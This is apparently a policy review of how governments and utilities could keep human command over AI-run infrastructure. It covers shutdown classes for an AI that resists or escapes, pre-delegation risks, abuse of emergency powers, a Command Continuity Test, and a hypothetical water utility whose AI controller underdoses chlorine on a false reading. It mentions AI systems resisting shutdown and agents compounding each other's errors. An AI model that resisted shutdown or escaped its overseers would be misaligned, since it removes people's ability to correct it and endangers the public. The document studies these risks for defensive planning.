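He prefers circuit breakers for accidents because they act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. If a system resists, officials would escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they verified that the threat was gone. He would use Class 2 only if humans were about to lose power over the future, because it could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

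Under Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class, the measure should do roughly as much damage as the incident. A fragile country must therefore let an incident grow worse before it acts. If the population has food and medicine in reserve, and the government can keep working without the network, a shutdown does less damage and leaders are more likely to order it in time. Confidence in survival had the opposite effect in the nuclear case, where a Soviet leader who trusted Perimeter could wait. The argument is plausible, but Gruetzemacher offers no evidence of how leaders decide, and a less damaging shutdown would also be easier to order on a false alarm.

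He also suggests that officials may need a protocol that defaults to a Class 2 shutdown when they cannot reach the people who control the infrastructure. This would be pre-delegation, with the danger Eisenhower saw in giving authority to commanders whose radios had failed. The danger may be greater here because a Class 1 measure can itself cut the network, and operators who lost contact that way might treat it as their signal to turn off the power.

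Gruetzemacher doubts that existing continuity of government plans offer much reassurance. Outsiders do not know whether American plans for feeding and supplying the population could withstand a national loss of infrastructure. Citing Graff's history of the bunker programmes, he argues that continuity planners faced a similar problem, preparing for civilisation-scale disruption under political constraints, and that their record is a reason for scepticism. He gives the argument only a sentence or two, but it is strong because continuity plans protect the government, while the harm from a shutdown depends mainly on whether citizens can eat and keep warm.

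Help from elsewhere may also be scarce. Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that American disaster relief sends responders from unaffected regions to the affected one, but that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many regions at once.

### A pilot study of what governments would need

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) try to work out what a government should prepare without predicting which crisis will come. They wrote 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action and a target, such as containing AI models already in use. For each pairing of a scenario and a capability, raters judge whether the capability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time and whether the response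 would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and the harm it might do to others.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities. It judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, and that some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 capabilities that had no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The order changed when the team counted only measures able to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32 per cent.

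These figures provide almost no evidence about how ready any government is. The raters were members of the research team, and they assumed a generally competent government rather than examining a real one. No capability received more than two ratings. Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative. Their cheapest proposal is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis beforehand. It doesn't depend on the numbers, since the players in RAND's exercises encountered the same need for coordination.

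### Emergency powers and a seizure of control

Officials who can suspend parts of a constitution or switch off networks could use a real or invented AI emergency to entrench themselves. The continuity clauses leave room for this. According to Daleo, Alabama's law would let two members of the 105-seat House pass a bill in that chamber if only three turned up after an attack. The 1959 template was also meant to stop courts from reviewing a legislature's decision to depart from its constitution. In an AI emergency, the people who gained these powers might also decide whether an attack had occurred and who the enemy was.

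AI could make it easier to seize power. A lecture published by LawAI argues that current AI technology expands presidential power, and divides the technology's capabilities into collecting data, analysing it and acting on the results. Acting on the results matters most in an emergency, because leaders have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. Fewer people have that chance when software executes the order.

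Some states' continuity clauses include limits. Michigan's, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Continuity of Government in Emergencies*, requires elections "as soon as possible", and Missouri has a similar rule. Rhode Island ends the special powers two years after an attack begins. In New Mexico, the governor must call the legislature within seven days. The legislature then stays in session throughout the emergency and can end the emergency by joint resolution. The Texas clause forbids suspending the state's bill of rights.

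Of these, New Mexico's legislative control looks strongest, because it does not rely on the people holding emergency power to give it up. It is also the hardest to activate, since it requires martial law in the state and declarations by both the governor and the president, which officials might be unable to obtain if communications failed. Michigan's rule sets no date, and a long shutdown could leave the state without the voter registers and working polling stations an election needs. Two years is a long time to govern under special powers if engineers can restore the network in weeks. None of these limits would restrain an arrangement as secret as Reagan's National Program Office, because legislators and courts cannot enforce rules against a body they do not know exists.

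Gruetzemacher would judge recovery partly by whether it leaves power concentrated, a test that goes beyond FEMA's rules for reconstitution.

### Preparations in Britain and the United States

Britain has a system for testing national preparedness but has not fully applied it to AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, or long-running pressure, rather than a possible sudden emergency. The assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk officials consider less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. In 2026 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, led an assessment of all 23 national response capabilities and for the first time had a team look for its weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues regard this assessment as the only current British route to planning for a sudden AI crisis, but found that no body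 was responsible for working out what such a crisis would demand of each department. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published AI scenarios for 2030, but these describe possible futures more than the actions departments would have to take.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) noted that FEMA's 2023 review had found significant gaps in the United States' general emergency planning, training, exercises and coordination. Mengesha and colleagues cite the White House's July 2025 AI action plan as an example of a government updating its incident-response plans. The Future Society, which works with officials on AI emergency preparedness, says that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The group has an interest in drawing attention to this gap, and the government may have classified plans.

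Reporting rules have moved faster. California has required developers to report serious AI incidents since January 2026 and the European Union since August, and New York will follow in January 2027. A report is useful only if the official who receives it can find out what happened and has the authority to stop it. A California official who learned of a dangerous system running in an Ohio data centre would have no power to turn it off and would need to know whom to call.

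## Keeping people in charge of infrastructure that relies on AI, 2025 to 2026

Cold War planners prepared for officials who were dead, missing or cut off. Where AI runs a service, the responsible officials may be alive, in office and able to communicate, yet unable to direct the systems that carry out their decisions or trust the information those systems give them. An order of succession does not help, because no office is empty. Part of the difficulty is legal. Neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). But even officials with the necessary legal powers can lose control if software acts before they can intervene or gives them false information.

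Military writers have described both problems. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy identifies an "authority gap" between the authority a commander holds and what an autonomous system does in the seconds before anyone can intervene. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that a system whose workings people cannot audit "reduces command authority to observation", however well it performs.

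In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false. Keating contrasts this case with a September 2026 CNN report about AI and false intelligence in the US military during the war with Iran. A person can reject a false report only if something outside the report gives a reason to doubt it.

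### Dependence in both directions

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. According to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, utilities use AI to balance loads and detect unusual behaviour in the grid, and transport agencies use it to coordinate traffic.

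It is less clear how much of this AI operates equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. Most of the uses listed in that guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), involve advising people or watching for faults. But some newer controllers run small models of their own, and some suppliers sell devices with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

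AI in turn needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. If a long blackout stopped the data centre running a grid operator's forecasting model, engineers would have to restart the grid without the model. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority because interruptions in data centres can put vital national functions at risk. Protecting data centres makes AI outages less likely, but it doesn't help when the AI is running and its output is wrong.

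Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse a mistake. They want governments and companies to apply established methods of managing risky technology now, before fixing problems becomes too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The comparison is a good argument for acting early. A power company that keeps its old controls and some people who understand them will probably spend less than one that has to replace both after an accident.

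### The Command Continuity Test

Business continuity planners traditionally ask whether an organisation can maintain or restore its critical work after a disruption. In *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?* (October 2026), written for the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, Scopelliti also asks whether the organisation can maintain or restore accountable human command. He was writing about AI agents that respond to emergencies on an organisation's behalf, but the question also applies to AI that runs the service itself. The table lists the five parts of his Command Continuity Test beside the nearest methods from government planning.

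| Capability | What people must be able to do | Nearest older method |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognise that the AI system is behaving abnormally | Passive triggers and Perimeter's sensors |
| Isolation | Separate it from the systems, credentials and tools it acts through | Dispersal |
| Authority recovery | Withdraw its permissions and return them to accountable people | The end of a pre-delegation |
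| Operational fallback | Continue essential work without it | Devolution |
| Reconstruction | Work out what it did before they regained control | Essential records |

Scopelliti argues that an organisation missing any one of these could have an excellent continuity plan and still lose control of the system carrying it out. He proposes the test but gives no results from trials.

He also defines a "Detection Gap", the time between an autonomous system crossing an authorised boundary and people noticing. After five seconds they may still be able to intervene, but a gap of five hours could be catastrophic. A shutdown switch is of little use until people know they need it. The acceptable gap depends on the process, since a fault can spread through a power grid in seconds, while a full reservoir may last for days.

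### An invented water utility

In a hypothetical water utility, an AI controller is allowed to vary the chlorine dose between limits that engineers have set. At two in the morning, a dirty sensor starts to overstate the chlorine level, so the controller cuts the dose to the permitted minimum. The minimum is enough on most days, but heavy rain has washed soil and leaves into the river, and this organic matter uses up the chlorine. The dose is now too low, even though the controller is running and acting within its authority. The screens in the control room look normal because they show the same false reading.

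**Detection.** Perimeter and FEMA's passive triggers both depend on an obvious sign, such as an explosion or a headquarters that stops responding. The utility's staff have no obvious sign, because every connection works and every reading looks right. They need an independent measurement, and CISA suggests training operators to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. If a technician tests the water by hand every six hours, people could drink unsafe water for almost six hours before anyone knows. By Scopelliti's definition, the Detection Gap has not started, because the controller has stayed within its authorised limits. The utility should measure the gap from the moment the water becomes unsafe.

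**Isolation.** Britain's Python plan would have moved parts of the government away from likely targets, on the assumption that the danger would come from outside. A faulty AI controller, however, is already inside the plant and has valid credentials. Operators have to cut it off from the dosing pumps without stopping other equipment that expects its signals. CISA advises operators to agree with suppliers beforehand on when the operators can disable AI features.

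**Authority recovery.** The plant manager still has her job and its legal powers, so she needs no successor. An officer acting on Eisenhower's advance permission would have known to stop once he heard from the president, but the controller's account keeps working until someone disables it, and the person able to do that may work for the supplier. Finding every such account can take time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* reports that most enterprises have at least 82 non-human identities for each human one.

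**Operational fallback.** Devolution would transfer the work to trained staff elsewhere. Distance protects them from a fire or a bomb, but not from a fault in the controllers that both plants bought from the same company. They also cannot turn this plant's valves from another city. The utility needs people on site who know how to set the dose themselves.

**Reconstruction.** The utility must work out which districts received the under-treated water so that it can tell residents there to boil their water. It needs the answer at once, whereas FEMA's planners leave their review until after the emergency. Estonia's data embassy protects registers that officials believe to be correct, but even a perfect copy of the controller's log would contain the false readings. Investigators would also need the hand samples and a way to tell the controller's changes from the operators'. CISA recommends giving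 AI its own identity in the logs. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 68 per cent of respondents could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents.

The hand samples matter at both the start and end of this example, but a utility might drop such routine work once its controller had performed well for a few years. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that industry is adopting AI faster than it is extending security monitoring. Lee runs an industrial security company, so he has an interest in making this claim, but the invented utility would have the same gap in monitoring.

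### Running a plant by hand

Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that only 15 per cent of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. Engineers, who would have to do the work, were less confident than security chiefs. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, the figure refers to organisations that could "fully sustain" manual operations, so some of the others might manage a reduced service. These answers are respondents' beliefs about their plants, and a drill could show that they are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

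Governments are asking operators to prepare to hold out for much longer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages them to be able to isolate vital systems from the internet and other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. CISA launched a programme of the same name in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for operators to be able to run in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise switching to manual control. An isolated plant can still use local automation, so these periods are not directly comparable with the 48 hours in the survey.

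Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes CISA's worst case, in which operators cannot trust their telecommunications or suppliers and attackers are already inside the control network. An AI controller that depends on its supplier's cloud would stop when the plant disconnected from outside networks, so a cyberattack drill would also show whether staff could work without the AI. The drill would show less about this if the controller ran on a computer inside the plant, because it would stay connected to the pumps.

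Fallback is expensive because it means paying for equipment and people that a company hopes never to use. According to a trade article reproduced on longform.social, CISA's programme pushes each operator to decide the minimum level of service it must maintain, and a lower minimum would cost less to keep in reserve. Pendleton and colleagues think AI investment has enough momentum to support the cost of resilience. But by their own account that investment is concentrated in a handful of companies, and a small town's water utility would not receive much of it. The law does not force operators to pay for fallback either. CISA's guidance on AI is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) describes the newer programme as non-binding, although the firm expects it to matter in lawsuits and insurance disputes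 after an incident.

Operators' manual skills are harder to keep in reserve than equipment. CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, but gives no figures for how fast this happens. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) similarly argue that military commanders' judgement develops through practice and weakens when they defer to a machine. They base their argument on the work of the military theorist Clausewitz. Both warnings are plausible, and a utility could test them cheaply by timing its operators in a manual drill each year.

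Real outages have so far been short. In early September 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suffered overlapping disruptions of about two to three hours (Slater-Robins, 2026, *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*). These were too brief to show much about lost skills, but they show that a second AI supplier may fail at the same time as the first. *From AI Regulation to Resilience Practice* (Strelczuk) points out that a company's target for restoring a service may become unrealistic once the service depends on somebody else's model. It recommends asking whether each critical service has a fallback without AI.

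### Machine speed and advance limits

The water utility's staff had hours to act, while defenders against a cyberattack may have seconds. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by an industry group called the OT Cyber Coalition, argues that attackers using AI can find weaknesses and target industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. The group held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and wants AI-enabled defences in industrial plants. For company computer systems, McKinsey's *Stable, secure, and scalable* recommends letting software fix common failures by itself, with people stepping in only when conditions are truly new. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says that in war, human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" against an enemy acting at machine speed.

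Scopelliti replies that AI agents can take wrong actions as quickly as right ones. In his example, one agent wrongly concludes that a core system is compromised and isolates it. A second agent detects the outage and redirects traffic, and a third treats the changed network as evidence of another problem. Within seconds, the agents' responses are adding to the disruption. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) likewise argue that AI built to handle statistical uncertainty struggles with cascading failures and crises beyond its training.

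McKinsey would also leave unfamiliar crises to people, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both still need to explain how anyone would recognise such a crisis in time. The people called in would also have had little practice if software had handled all the ordinary failures.

Some recent attacks did not require a faster defence. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should not have been on the internet, and some had default passwords or none. When an attack does move in seconds, automatic action is easiest to justify if people can undo it. Blocking a suspicious connection does little harm if the alarm was false, but a change to water treatment can't be undone once people have drunk the water.

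Operators can decide in advance which actions software may take alone. Sharma and Pursiainen propose bounded autonomy, with four modes of human oversight matched to different sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. CISA recommends setting safe operating bounds and thresholds at which a plant returns to systems without AI. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and warns that when AI is in direct control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

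Such limits resemble pre-delegation, but Eisenhower's commanders would have used their authority only in an extreme emergency. An AI controller uses its authority all day, with its supervisors in the next room. A commander could also doubt a report that met the written conditions and wait for another. The water utility's limits did not help because the engineers had not foreseen a false reading on a day of heavy rain. A supplier that shipped the same limits to 200 plants would repeat the mistake in all of them.

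A utility could also follow the Soviet practice of activating authority only in a crisis. Its defensive software would only advise operators until one of them declared an attack. Like Perimeter, this arrangement would fail if the attack came before the declaration.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) applies nuclear safeguards to armed forces run by AI. Torges would authenticate orders, limit how much of the force any one part of the command system can reach, and check the orders themselves, for example by requiring more than one party to approve them. Authentication would not have helped the water utility, since the command to lower the dose was genuine. Limiting each controller to one plant would have contained the damage, and requiring a second approval for any large cut in the dose might have prevented it. Torges expects commanders to resist checks on their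 own orders because those checks constrain them. A utility manager might object to needing someone qualified awake at two in the morning to approve changes.
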